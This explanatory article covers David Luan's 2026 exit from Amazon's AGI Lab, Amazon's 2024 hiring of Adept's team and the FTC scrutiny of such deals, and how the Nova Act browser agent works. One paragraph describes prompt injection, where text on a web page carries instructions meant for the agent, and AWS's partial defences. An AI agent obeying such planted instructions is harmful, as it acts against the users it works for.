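# David Luan's Departure from Amazon's AGI Lab

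## What Luan announced and who he is

David Luan is an AI researcher and startup founder who ran Amazon's AGI Lab, a research group in San Francisco, from December 2024 until February 2026. The lab worked on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as clicking and typing. Its first major release, in March 2025, was Nova Act, a model and toolkit for agents that work in a web browser. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Amazon also has a division called AGI, so an "AGI" job title there doesn't mean the company has built such a system.

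On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Luan wrote on LinkedIn that he would leave Amazon at the end of that week, after about twenty months there, "to cook up something new". He wrote that he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities, but did not say where. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Amazon declined to comment beyond the post. *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving* (Bonifield, 2026), published in The Verge the next day, also relied on Luan's own words for the announcement.

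Most of what the public learned that week therefore came from Luan, and people are usually polite in farewell posts. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* has the longest extracts from his. Luan thanked four executives by name, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He called the decision hard and said he was sad to leave the team, which would be "in great hands" with Peter DeSantis.

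DeSantis, a senior vice president with 27 years at Amazon, already oversaw the company's custom chips and quantum computing work and had taken charge of the AGI division two months earlier. So Luan was pointing to the executive above the lab rather than to someone who would take over his daily work. GeekWire found that Bryan Silverthorn, a director of applied science who had come to Amazon with Luan, was still leading research on training the agent models.

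Reports disagree about the month he left. CRN's *5 Huge AWS Departures And Hires Of 2026* (2026) puts his exit in March, but it also quotes him saying he would leave at the end of the week. The Friday of that week was 27 February, so February is the better date.

### The lab's place inside Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents out computing power and sells access to AI models from Amazon and other companies. The AGI organisation is a separate, company-wide division that builds large AI models, including the Nova family, which Amazon first released in December 2024. Luan's AGI Lab was a small group within that division.

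Rohit Prasad, Amazon's head scientist for AGI, led the AGI organisation from its start in 2023 until the end of 2025, according to Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*. Prasad reported directly to Jassy, according to *The head of Amazon's AGI team is leaving*, Reportify's repost of a Business Insider story. That put the division outside AWS, even though AWS sold what it made. When Jassy handed the division to DeSantis in December 2025, he left AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, to announce AWS's new structure, according to the memo Amazon published.

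Luan worked closely with AWS, but his lab belonged to Amazon's AGI organisation. People mistake him for an AWS executive because Nova Act reached customers as an AWS service, and Luan wrote with some pride about launching "our own tier-1 AWS service". CRN listed him among departing AWS executives.

Amazon announced the lab, formally named the Amazon AGI SF Lab, on 9 December 2024, the same day TechCrunch published *Amazon forms a new AI agent-focused lab led by Adept co-founder* (2024). Luan headed the lab and signed the announcement with Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had joined Amazon that year from Covariant, a robotics startup he co-founded. Abbeel was listed as an "Amazon Scholar" in robotics, though Luan later said the two had started the lab together.

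Amazon said the purpose was to develop "foundational capabilities" for agents that could act "in the digital and physical worlds". Luan and Abbeel said such an agent would have to act in real settings, learn from human feedback, correct its own course and work out what its user wanted. Their main technical idea was to combine large language models with reinforcement learning. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the behaviour that scores well.

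Luan explained why he wanted both language models and reinforcement learning in Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025), a podcast interview he gave two months after the lab opened. He said that a model that has only learned to predict text does roughly what people did in its training data, and tends to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Reinforcement learning can find things that no person has written down, but a model that starts with no knowledge would take far too long to rediscover human language, let alone how to file a tax return. He therefore wanted to start with a language model, which supplies what people already know, and improve it through reinforcement learning. The milestone he was waiting for was a recipe that let him give an agent any task in training, come back some days later and find that it succeeded every time.

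Luan and Abbeel kept the lab small on purpose, writing that a lean team would get more computing power per person. They asked for "a few dozen" recruits, including physicists, mathematicians and people from quantitative finance. Amazon repeated the request on its recruitment page, where it presented the San Francisco lab alongside the teams working on Nova. The first members came from Adept, Luan's previous startup. In its report on Amazon's closure of the San Francisco site in July 2026, GeekWire put that founding group at several dozen people and, citing the news site The Information, the lab's peak at about 80. The peak figure is second-hand, but it fits the hiring plan. By early 2026 the group also had people in Boston, according to CRN.

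Luan's title was vice president of Autonomy. Amazon used it under his own announcement, and GeekWire used it when he left. The title probably dates from his first weeks at the company. According to an internal memo behind Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024), he was joining the "AGI autonomy team" under Prasad, half a year before the lab existed. He is sometimes called vice president of "agents", which describes his work rather than his title. He also described his work this way, telling Unsupervised Learning that at Amazon "I cover agents".

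### From video search to OpenAI

Luan has a degree in applied mathematics and political science from Yale. Yale Daily News reported that he received a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 over two years to forgo school and other jobs. He wanted to build robots at first, and planned to use the grant to make one that could do household chores. He later said he came to work on AI because the biggest constraint on robots was how clever their software was.

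His first company was Dextro, which he founded with Sanchit Arora in 2013, according to AlleyWatch, a New York startup news site. Dextro made software that recognised what was happening in a video, so that people could search footage the way they search text. TASER International, a maker of stun weapons and police body cameras now called Axon, bought Dextro in February 2017. The company said in *TASER Makes Two Acquisitions to Create "Axon AI"* (2017) that Dextro's technology would be the backbone of a new AI group for police video. Luan became Axon's director of AI but did not stay long.

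Later in 2017 he joined OpenAI, then a small research lab. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, he said he was about the 30th or 35th hire. He recalled that on his second or third day, two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, asked him to take over the staff who reported to them so they could get back to technical work. He then led engineering for two and a half to three years.

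Luan was probably a director of engineering there first and then a vice president. CRN called him a former director. Masters of Scale's *David Luan*, a speaker's biography from his Adept years, lists him as vice president from 2017 to 2020, and both podcast hosts introduced him as a former vice president. Lessie AI, a site that compiles career profiles automatically, lists both titles and dates the vice presidency from July 2018 to September 2020. The site is not very reliable, since it also lists him as Adept's chief executive until December 2024, months after he had joined Amazon. But a promotion in 2018 would account for all of these accounts, and vice president is the title he held when he left.

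Much of Luan's reputation rests on his part in the GPT models, the series of OpenAI large language models that led to ChatGPT. In his farewell post, he wrote that he "was lucky to incubate the first GPTs". CRN changed this to say that he "helped create GPT".

There is good evidence that Luan contributed to GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model, and Luan is the fourth of its six authors. The paper showed that a model trained only to predict the next word on millions of web pages began to translate, summarise and answer questions without specific training in these tasks. Luan said he had rushed to help the lead author, Alec Radford, finish the paper. He also demonstrated a slightly larger version of the model to Microsoft's leaders at the last meeting before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and stayed up the night before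 worrying about what they might type into it.

His link to the original GPT is much weaker. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as the successor to GPT, which the company had published in June 2018. When Latent Space asked whether he had overlapped with the earlier model, Luan said he did not quite remember and thought he had been joining at around that time. If he arrived in 2017, he was there when it came out, but he may not have worked on it. He said GPT-2 was the last paper he really got to touch before his job became building a research organisation, and he described himself as a worried manager watching GPT-3 train.

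"Incubate" is a fair word for all this, and a better one than "create". Masters of Scale also credits him with shipping two image models, CLIP and DALL-E. OpenAI published those in January 2021, when he seems to have already been at Google for several months, so any work he did on them would have been early in their development.

### Google and Adept

Luan was at Google from about September 2020 to November 2021, leading its work on large language models. The Masters of Scale biography says he co-led Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups. In conversation he also said he co-led it, and then described himself more modestly as one of its leads.

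Luan came away from Google with a view about how to organise research. Google had invented the transformer, the design underneath the GPT models, and had far more computing power than OpenAI. But its researchers held credits that they spent on chips in an internal market. Luan told Latent Space that anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. He thought OpenAI won because it put its people and machines behind a few big bets. Luan had been on the winning side, and he offered little evidence beyond his own experience. But the lab he later set up at Amazon recognisably followed the same thinking, with a small team and a large share of computing power for each researcher.

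He was also getting frustrated with what language models could not do. He told Unsupervised Learning that they could write a rap song, but a model asked to order a pizza would respond as if it worked at Domino's. At Google, he started working on ways for a model to decide when to use an outside tool, and in January 2022 he and several colleagues started Adept to pursue the problem full time. Adept trained models to operate ordinary software through the screen, as an office worker does, and sold the results to businesses. It raised about $420 million.

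Luan's definition of AGI comes out of this work and is narrower than the usual one. He dislikes definitions built around replacing people, and defines AGI as a model that can do anything useful that a person does on a computer. In 2025 he added a second test, that the model should learn a new task as fast as a capable human generalist, and said that either was "really not that far away". So when he wrote a year later that he was leaving "with AGI so close", he was probably talking about software that can do office work rather than a machine that outthinks people at everything.

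He defines an agent just as strictly, as something that takes a goal and completes every step of the job correctly, in as few steps as possible. In 2024, he complained that many of the products companies were selling as agents did not meet that standard.

Amazon hired Luan, four of his co-founders and other Adept staff in June 2024 through an acqui-hire, a deal in which a company hires a startup's key people, and often licenses its technology, without buying the startup. AWSInsider (2024) compared the deal to Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection, another AI startup, earlier that year. Adept continued under a new chief executive with about 20 employees.

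## How Amazon hired Adept's team without buying the company

Luan started Adept with a group that included Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two Google researchers who had helped invent the transformer. The company raised $65 million in early 2022 and another $350 million in March 2023 (Adept, 2023). General Catalyst and Spark Capital led that second round, and Microsoft and Nvidia also invested. Forbes, citing anonymous sources, reported a valuation of at least $1 billion.

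Vaswani and Parmar left Adept in late 2022 to start Essential AI, which was also trying to build agents for businesses, according to Garfinkle and Goldman (2024) in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say*. Adept had therefore lost two of its best-known researchers about eighteen months before Amazon hired most of the others.

### What Adept had built

Adept showed its first large model in September 2022. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) describes a transformer that worked through a Chrome browser extension. The extension gave the model a view of the visible part of a web page, prepared so that different sites would look similar. The model then chose one of the buttons, boxes or links on the page and clicked, typed or scrolled. After each action it got a new view and chose again, until it had completed the user's typed request.

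In the demonstration videos, ACT-1 completed a task in Salesforce, a sales database, that would normally take ten or more clicks. It also worked in spreadsheets, looked up facts it didn't know and corrected a mistake after one piece of human feedback. The videos were good evidence that the idea could work, but Adept said it had sped them up and didn't report how often the model succeeded, so they were little evidence that a business could rely on ACT-1.

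A year later Adept began giving away some of its models. Its blog lists Persimmon-8B, a language model, in September 2023 and Fuyu-8B, which reads both text and images, in October. Adept described Fuyu-8B as a small version of the model in its own product.

Fuyu had an unusually simple design. Many models that read images use a separate network, called an image encoder, to turn the picture into something the language model can use. According to Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, Fuyu has no encoder and instead cuts the image into patches, which it feeds directly into the same transformer that reads the words. This lets it accept images of any size or shape, which helps an agent because computer screens vary a lot and often contain small print that would blur if the image had to shrink to a standard size.

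The largest model Adept announced was Fuyu-Heavy, in January 2024. Adept (2024) called it the third most capable model of its kind in the world, behind OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra, which it said were 10 to 20 times bigger. Some of the evidence for third place was weak. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, Fuyu-Heavy scored 48.3, just ahead of Google's smaller Gemini Pro at 47.9 and well behind Gemini Ultra at 59.4. It beat both Google models on a test of reading diagrams. These were Adept's own comparisons, but they suggest that the small company was getting a lot out of limited computing power. Adept trained the model on a cluster that Microsoft provided, and was already working on a successor.

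Adept was much less successful at selling its products. In its June 2024 post, which Neowin's *Amazon poaches co-founders from agentic AI firm Adept* quotes, it said it had "happy beta customers" and had automated work with up to dozens of steps. Those customers were trying an unfinished product, and *Amazon Onboards Adept*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, says Adept had still been planning to release a full agent product that year. Garfinkle and Goldman reported that it had struggled to win major customers.

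The Information reported in May 2024 that Adept was exploring a sale or partnership with companies including Meta. On 18 June, two sources told Garfinkle and Goldman that Adept had signed a term sheet, an outline of a deal, with Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesperson said Microsoft had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". The denial didn't rule out Microsoft hiring the staff and licensing the technology, and both sources had said the deal wasn't a standard acquisition. Ten days later, Adept announced that its leaders were going to Amazon.

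Adept said it had been trying to do two expensive things at once, training large general-purpose models and building a product on top of them. Continuing would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", so it would now concentrate on the product, using the models it already had. This suggests that Adept was running short of money or expected to. Michael Cusumano, a business professor at MIT, told O'Brien and Parvini of the Associated Press that Adept's leaders might have decided that they had "no real future" and lacked the funds to compete.

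### What moved and what stayed

Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's AGI organisation, described the deal in a memo to staff, which GeekWire published in full. The four co-founders who came with Luan were Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Prasad mentioned only "a few other deeply talented team members" besides them, which understated the number. *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Adept kept about a third of its employees. If that third was the 20 or so people who stayed, Adept had about 60 employees and lost about 40. GeekWire found around 100 on LinkedIn, but LinkedIn counts often include people who have left.

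Most of the new arrivals reported to Luan, although a few product designers went to Amazon's devices division. From the start, Luan also ran an existing Amazon group called Automations, which used large models to automate work in software and physical settings.

Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, its family of models that handle text and images, and a few datasets. The licence was non-exclusive, so Adept could still use all of these and license them to other companies. Adept kept its name, its owners and its business customers. Zach Brock, its head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product.

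Adept kept everything it owned, but it had few people left who could build the next model. Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B both list Elsen, Odena and Nye as authors, and all three went to Amazon.

### What Amazon paid

Bensinger (2024) reported in *Amazon nabs SF startup Adept's cofounders to bolster AI efforts* that Amazon had agreed to pay Adept a licence fee. Amazon did not disclose the amount. Most public information about the money comes from Albergotti, who relied on people briefed on the deal. He reported that Adept would receive about $25 million and that investors who had put in $414 million would roughly get their money back.

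In an older Silicon Valley acqui-hire, the buyer purchased the whole startup to get its engineers, so every shareholder got part of the price. Amazon bought no shares in Adept and did not pay its investors directly. Adept's co-founders arranged for the investors to recover their money from what Amazon paid. Some of Albergotti's sources said Luan oversaw the process.

The $25 million was more likely money left to fund the smaller Adept than the licence fee. Amazon paid nearly $440 million in total if it also covered the whole refund, and less if Adept covered part of the refund with its own unspent cash. *The AI Capital Markets Are Rewriting Every Rule in Venture History*, a web page about AI investment, puts the deal at $330 million. That would fit Adept having covered part of the refund, but the page gives no source for the figure, and the true total remains unknown.

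The refund also has little independent support. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, a Harvard Business Law Review article, that Adept's investors only recouped their investment, but she cites Albergotti for this.

What the staff received is even less clear. Amazon has not published the pay it offered the people it hired. Employees who stayed at Adept may have owned shares in the company, but whether they got anything for them is unclear. Hutchinson notes that venture capital investors normally have the right to get their money back before other shareholders are paid. Strictly speaking, that right applies to a sale, and this wasn't one, but a payment that only just covered the investors would probably have left little for anyone else. The companies also haven't said whether the agreement limited what Adept could do afterwards.

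Amazon said it did not consider the deal an acquisition because it wasn't interested in owning Adept's business or technology. It still paid for a licence, as Microsoft had that March when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot startup. A Microsoft spokesperson said the payment was meant to keep Inflection's investors from losing money and to prevent lawsuits accusing the new hires of stealing trade secrets. Hutchinson adds that a licence protects a startup's directors, who might otherwise face claims that they had let its most valuable people leave without getting anything in return.

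Amazon probably had these reasons too, but it also used what it licensed. Prasad wrote that the licence would speed up Amazon's work on agents. In his 2026 farewell post, quoted by CRN, Luan wrote that his team had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept". A training recipe is mostly knowledge in people's heads, and the licence let those people keep using it at Amazon with little fear of being sued.

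### Why Amazon could complete the deal without telling regulators

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large acquisitions before completing them. They must then wait while officials decide whether the deal would harm competition. The size threshold was $119.5 million in 2024. For 2026 it is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

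If Albergotti's figures are roughly right, Amazon probably paid well over the threshold. But the threshold applies only to acquisitions. *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the Act covers the purchase of assets, of voting shares, or of a controlling interest in a business that isn't a corporation.

Amazon acquired no voting shares or other controlling interest in Adept. It hired Adept's employees, but a company doesn't own its employees, who can resign and work elsewhere. Adept's technology is an asset, but a non-exclusive licence lets the buyer use it while the seller keeps it and can license it to others. An exclusive licence would be much harder to distinguish from a sale, because the seller could no longer license the technology to anyone else. Amazon could therefore argue that it had hired some people and bought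 permission to use some software, and that neither was an acquisition.

This argument has a weak point, because the merger rules also forbid companies from structuring a deal to avoid notification. Whether Amazon broke that rule would depend largely on why it chose this structure. If it wanted only the people, it had an ordinary business reason not to buy the company. If its lawyers first planned a purchase and then redesigned it to avoid a filing, the case against it would be much stronger. The public evidence doesn't settle this. WilmerHale advises companies making such deals to consider writing down why they decided not to notify.

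The FTC and the Justice Department can investigate and challenge any deal that harms competition, whatever its form or size, even if the notification rules don't cover it. But staying outside those rules let Amazon move faster. Hutchinson cites research showing that significant merger investigations now take nearly a year on average, and by the time an agency hears about a deal like this one, the staff may already have moved.

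### What the FTC did

The FTC quickly asked Amazon for more information about the hiring and the licence, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024), published on 16 July. Albergotti later confirmed that the agency had sent a list of questions, which has never been made public. Reuters called this an informal inquiry and noted that such inquiries often go no further. The FTC was already investigating whether Microsoft had designed the Inflection deal to avoid merger disclosure.

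There is no sign that the Amazon inquiry led to a case. Hutchinson writes that both investigations appear to have stalled after the change of presidential administration in January 2025. She may be right, but she cites Albergotti's article from August 2024, which is too early to show it.

The FTC's main related publication in this period was a January 2025 staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025). It grew out of questions about investments such as Amazon's in Anthropic, where the AI company kept its staff, rather than hiring deals like the one with Adept.

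The new administration was friendlier to AI companies, but its officials still questioned these deals. In January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notification. The next day, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was beginning to examine whether acqui-hires were attempts to get around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). He did not think a single rule could cover them all. In February, the law firm Mintz (2026) noted that there was still little guidance or litigation on such deals.

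The language then got stronger. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, reported in March that the FTC's top antitrust official thought these deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting requirements. This came close to accusing companies of breaking the rule against avoidance, though the official was speaking about such deals in general, not Amazon's in particular.

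In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed, which mattered because a completed deal is hard to undo. He was still studying whether the agency had the powers it needed, and had asked the public whether the notification rules should change. He also told companies that they no longer had any reason to be clever, because "you get a fair shake at the commission."

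Ferguson seemed more worried about companies avoiding review than about what a review would find. He described the market for large language models as very competitive and thought buyers usually wanted a startup's technology to improve their own products rather than to eliminate a rival. On that view, the FTC might well have allowed Amazon to buy Adept outright if Amazon had asked.

### Three similar deals

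Amazon's deal with Adept was the second of four such deals in six months. The figures for Inflection and Character.AI, another chatbot startup, come from Hutchinson. GeekWire reported on the hiring from Covariant, Pieter Abbeel's robotics startup.

| Deal | Date | Who moved | Reported payment | What investors got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, and almost all staff | About $650 million | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
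| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | Five co-founders and about two-thirds of staff | No confirmed total | Roughly their money back |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | Noam Shazeer, a co-founder, and several key employees | $2.7 billion | About 2.5 times their money, on one estimate |
| Amazon–Covariant | August 2024 | Three founders and about 25% of staff | $380 million plus $20 million later, according to a whistleblower | Not disclosed |

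Adept's investors did the worst of the three groups whose returns are known, but still better than they might have if the company had run out of money.

The Covariant deal is the most useful comparison, because Amazon made it two months after Adept's and a whistleblower later complained about the terms. Fabbri's *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws* summarises a Washington Post report on the complaint. The whistleblower said the $380 million price was far above the notification threshold, and that the agreement restricted Covariant's ability to sell its technology to other companies. *Covariant (company)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, adds that the complaint went to the FTC, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that Amazon was to pay a further $20 million a year after closing.

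Amazon had described its Covariant licence as non-exclusive. If the whistleblower is right about the restrictions, that description is misleading, because a non-exclusive licence is supposed to leave a startup free to license its technology to others. Amazon says the structure was legal. There is no similar allegation about Adept, but the terms of that agreement are secret, so we can't tell whether it had such restrictions.

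### Was it a bad deal for anyone else?

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department in July 2024 asking them to act against consolidation in AI. He told O'Brien and Parvini that big technology companies were avoiding formal purchases to escape antitrust scrutiny, and would carry on until the FTC started investigating the deals. John Coyle, a law professor at the University of North Carolina who co-wrote an early academic study of acqui-hires, agreed that Amazon was clearly trying to avoid antitrust problems. He called the deal "a straight up poach" rather than an acqui-hire.

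Critics fear that the deal harms competition because of the company it leaves behind, which Cusumano described as still "functioning but not really competing". In a speech that WilmerHale quotes, Meador raised the possibility that a large company might hire scarce experts mainly to keep them away from its rivals. That doesn't fit Amazon's behaviour very well, since it put Luan's team to work and released their agent within nine months. Cusumano's description fits better, because Adept had been training models that it compared with Google's, and after the deal it planned to rely on what it already had.

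Critics also object to how these deals divide the money. In a normal purchase, a junior engineer with shares gets the same price per share as the founder. Hutchinson argues that in deals like Amazon's, most of the gain goes to the founders and engineers the buyer wants, while investors and the remaining employees get less than they would from a sale. She expects investors to demand new contract terms, such as a right to veto these deals or to hold an auction when a buyer proposes one.

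Albergotti gave the best defence of the deal. Adept had people, a small sales business and some AI models, and he thought Amazon wanted only the people. Amazon could have offered them large bonuses and paid nobody else. But the founders might want to raise money again, so they had good reason not to abandon their investors, and the payment solved that problem. He argued that stopping such deals would either keep people in jobs they wanted to leave or make investors more cautious about funding startups.

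Albergotti is right about the practical choice Adept's founders faced. Training competitive models was getting more expensive every year, and the company had few customers to pay for it. Amazon had the computing power they needed. Investors, he wrote, wanted big returns rather than refunds, but getting their money back was better than losing it all.

This is a good argument that the deal was reasonable for the people who made it, but a weaker one for skipping review. Amazon could have described Adept's weakness in a merger filing, and the FTC could have checked that description against Adept's accounts. Albergotti's claim that Amazon wanted only the people is also hard to reconcile with Prasad's memo and Luan's later account of using Adept's training methods. But review would have taken time, and a startup short of money may not have a year to wait. The normal process that critics want for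 these deals would need to be fast enough for a company in Adept's position.

### How many of them stayed

Amazon paid a lot to hire a particular group of people, and most of the group's leaders stayed for a fairly short time. When Luan announced his departure, GeekWire checked the LinkedIn profiles of the five co-founders who had joined with him.

| Co-founder | Time at Amazon | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
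| Erich Elsen | Four months | Databricks |
| Augustus Odena | About a year | Meta |
| Maxwell Nye | About a year | Meta |
| David Luan | About twenty months | Not named when he left |
| Kelsey Szot | Still there in February 2026 | None at that date |

Elsen must have left before or around the time the AGI Lab opened in December 2024. Odena and Nye stayed at least until Nova Act was released in March 2025. So within about a year, Amazon had lost all three co-founders named on Adept's open models. Pay may have affected the timing, but their contracts are not public.

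It is unclear whether Szot and Bryan Silverthorn, who also came from Adept, stayed at Amazon after February 2026. GeekWire's report on the San Francisco closure that July mentions neither of them.

That report, citing The Information, says more than a dozen of the people hired from Adept had left by then, including Luan. If Amazon hired about 40, at least a third had gone in two years. That is a large share, but much smaller than the four out of five co-founders who left. It makes sense that the founders went first, since they were the best known and probably had the most offers.

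Luan wrote in his farewell post that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The co-founders' next jobs don't establish that claim. Databricks mainly sells data software, and GeekWire gives only Odena's and Nye's job titles at Meta and doesn't say whether they work on agents there.

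## How Nova Act works and how well it performed

Nova Act combines the lab's browser model with a software development kit (SDK) that lets developers control the model from a Python script. A company might use it to copy orders from one website to another, or to check every night that customers can still book through its own site.

The lab chose these dull jobs on purpose. Amazon staff sometimes called their systems "normcore agents" because they had to be exceptionally good at simple, boring actions, according to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*. In Amazon's *The wide (and widening) world of tools and tool calling*, product manager Lori Knapp explained that people get around the web with a few building blocks, such as searching, filtering and picking a date. The lab wanted the model to get "reliably good" at those first.

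### From an instruction to a click

AWS's *Nova Act SDK*, the toolkit's documentation, begins with an example on a mock travel website that sells flights to other planets. The script gives the starting page's address and one instruction in plain English, to find flights from Boston to Wolf on 22 February.

AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, a technical description of the service, describes the next steps as of December 2025. The SDK opens the page in a browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to AWS with the instruction. The model, which reads both images and text, writes out its reasoning about what is on the screen and what to do, then chooses an action, such as clicking the departure box. Safety filters check the model's output before AWS sends it back. The SDK then carries out the action with Playwright, a tool that lets code click and type in a browser.

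The SDK takes another screenshot, and the process repeats. In the flight example, the second screenshot would show the cursor in the departure box, and the model would probably type "Boston". The model continues until it decides the task is finished.

Nova Act works from screenshots, which makes it less fragile than older browser automation, where a programmer writes code for every click and the code breaks when the site changes. At AWS's annual conference, a speaker from the lab compared the model to a person using an unfamiliar email program, according to an automatic transcript Kazuya published as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. That person looks for a pen icon or a button marked "compose" or "new", probably near the top, and usually finds it. The speaker gave only the name Kelsey and was probably Kelsey Szot, the Adept co-founder.

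The model also uses the new screenshot to judge whether the last click had the intended effect and whether anything remains to do. If it wrongly judges that the task is finished, the script may carry on as though it were. Failures are easier to catch when the model concludes that a task is impossible or runs out of steps, because the SDK then raises an error that the programmer can write code to handle. The default limit is 30 steps, the maximum is 100, and a browser session lasts at most 30 minutes.

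Nova Act can't operate desktop programs or the browser's own pop-ups, such as a request to share the user's location. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a web page contains instructions meant for the agent. AWS trained the model to ignore such text but doesn't guarantee that it will, and recommends that developers restrict which websites the agent may visit.

### Splitting a booking into small commands

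A programmer can give Nova Act a whole job in one instruction, but AWS found that it worked most reliably on tasks of fewer than 30 steps. The documentation gives an example of what not to do, a single request for a cheap hotel with the highest star rating, a rental car nearby and a table for lunch. It suggests these separate commands instead:

1. Search for hotels in Houston for two adults between two dates.
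2. Sort the results by average customer review.
3. Book the first hotel that costs $100 or less, with two queen beds if possible, and return its address.
4. Book a restaurant for two near that address at 12:30.
5. Search for car rental places near that address and open the closest one's website.
6. Rent a small car for the same dates, with pick-up and drop-off at noon.

Ordinary Python code connects the commands. It fills in the dates, stores the address from the third command and inserts it into the next two, so the model doesn't have to remember the address through dozens of screens. The model also has fewer decisions to make, because "the highest star rating" has become a sorting order and a price limit. (This changes the job slightly, since a hotel's star rating isn't the same as its customer reviews.)

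The code can also check progress between commands. A programmer can have the model answer "Am I logged in?" with yes or no, and send it to the login page if the answer is no. The model answers from what is on the screen, so it can get this wrong too. Code that reads the page's text directly and compares the price with $100 would be a safer check, but someone has to write it and update it when the site changes.

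To keep passwords out of the model's instructions, AWS recommends having the model click on the password field and then having ordinary code type the password. A later screenshot could still capture the password if it is visible on the page. The script can stop and ask a person to take over when a purchase needs approval or a CAPTCHA appears, a puzzle that many sites use to block automated visitors.

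Amazon said in its launch post that it chose this design because agents given only a high-level goal still needed "constant human hovering and supervision". Smaller commands reduced the supervision, but a developer who has written six commands for a hotel, a restaurant and a car has already done much of the planning. Nova Act used this way therefore falls somewhat short of Luan's strict definition of an agent.

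### Why a 90% success rate per step is too low

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

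An agent that gets nine clicks out of ten right will fail most ten-step jobs. To complete a 20-step job 90% of the time, an agent must get each step right about 99.5% of the time (the twentieth root of 0.9).

Retries make multi-step jobs much more reliable. If each step fails 10% of the time, a ten-step job succeeds 35% of the time. If the script detects every failure and retries once, both attempts fail only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 90%. But a script can only retry the failures it detects. If it detects half of them, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole job only 57%.

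The second attempt also needs a fair chance of working, and a model that misreads a calendar will often misread it the same way again. Some mistakes are hard to undo, since clicking "pay" twice could buy two rooms. One of AWS's hotel examples tells the agent to stop when it reaches the page for customer details or payment.

Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly, because some steps are much harder than others and a good agent can notice that it has opened the wrong page and go back. In July 2025, Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* reported that one instruction had led to 93 reliable steps. Two companies, Rackspace Technology and Alvee Health, were using Nova Act to register people for public benefits. An agent that couldn't recover from mistakes would need to get about 99.9% of steps right to complete a 93-step job nine times out of ten. At 99% per step,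 it would still succeed about 39% of the time, so a single good run is impressive but is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again.

### Learning on imitation websites

It isn't clear how much of Nova Act came from Adept. Luan credited Adept's training methods, and Amazon had licensed Adept's technology, but Amazon doesn't mention Adept in its main posts about Nova Act. The December 2025 version ran on a customized Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's own models, so Adept probably contributed people and methods more than a finished model.

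In the first stage of training, the underlying model gained general knowledge from public, licensed and Amazon-owned data. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, it learned from human-labelled examples to break a task into steps and choose browser actions. Amazon thought simple demonstrations weren't enough for complex jobs. Such demonstrations usually show a task going well, so the model gets little practice at recovering when something goes wrong.

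The lab trained the model with reinforcement learning (RL) on imitation websites, which it called gyms. The speaker in Kazuya's transcript said the lab had built hundreds of them, with the kinds of menus, forms and filters that customers use at work. The lab gave the model a task without specifying the steps, and checked only whether the site ended up in the right state.

If the task were to book a flight, for example, the check might be whether a booking exists with the right passenger, route and date. The model might search by city in one attempt and browse a calendar in another, and over many attempts it learns which approach tends to work. AWS said RL encouraged the model to explore and to recover when a page behaved unexpectedly.

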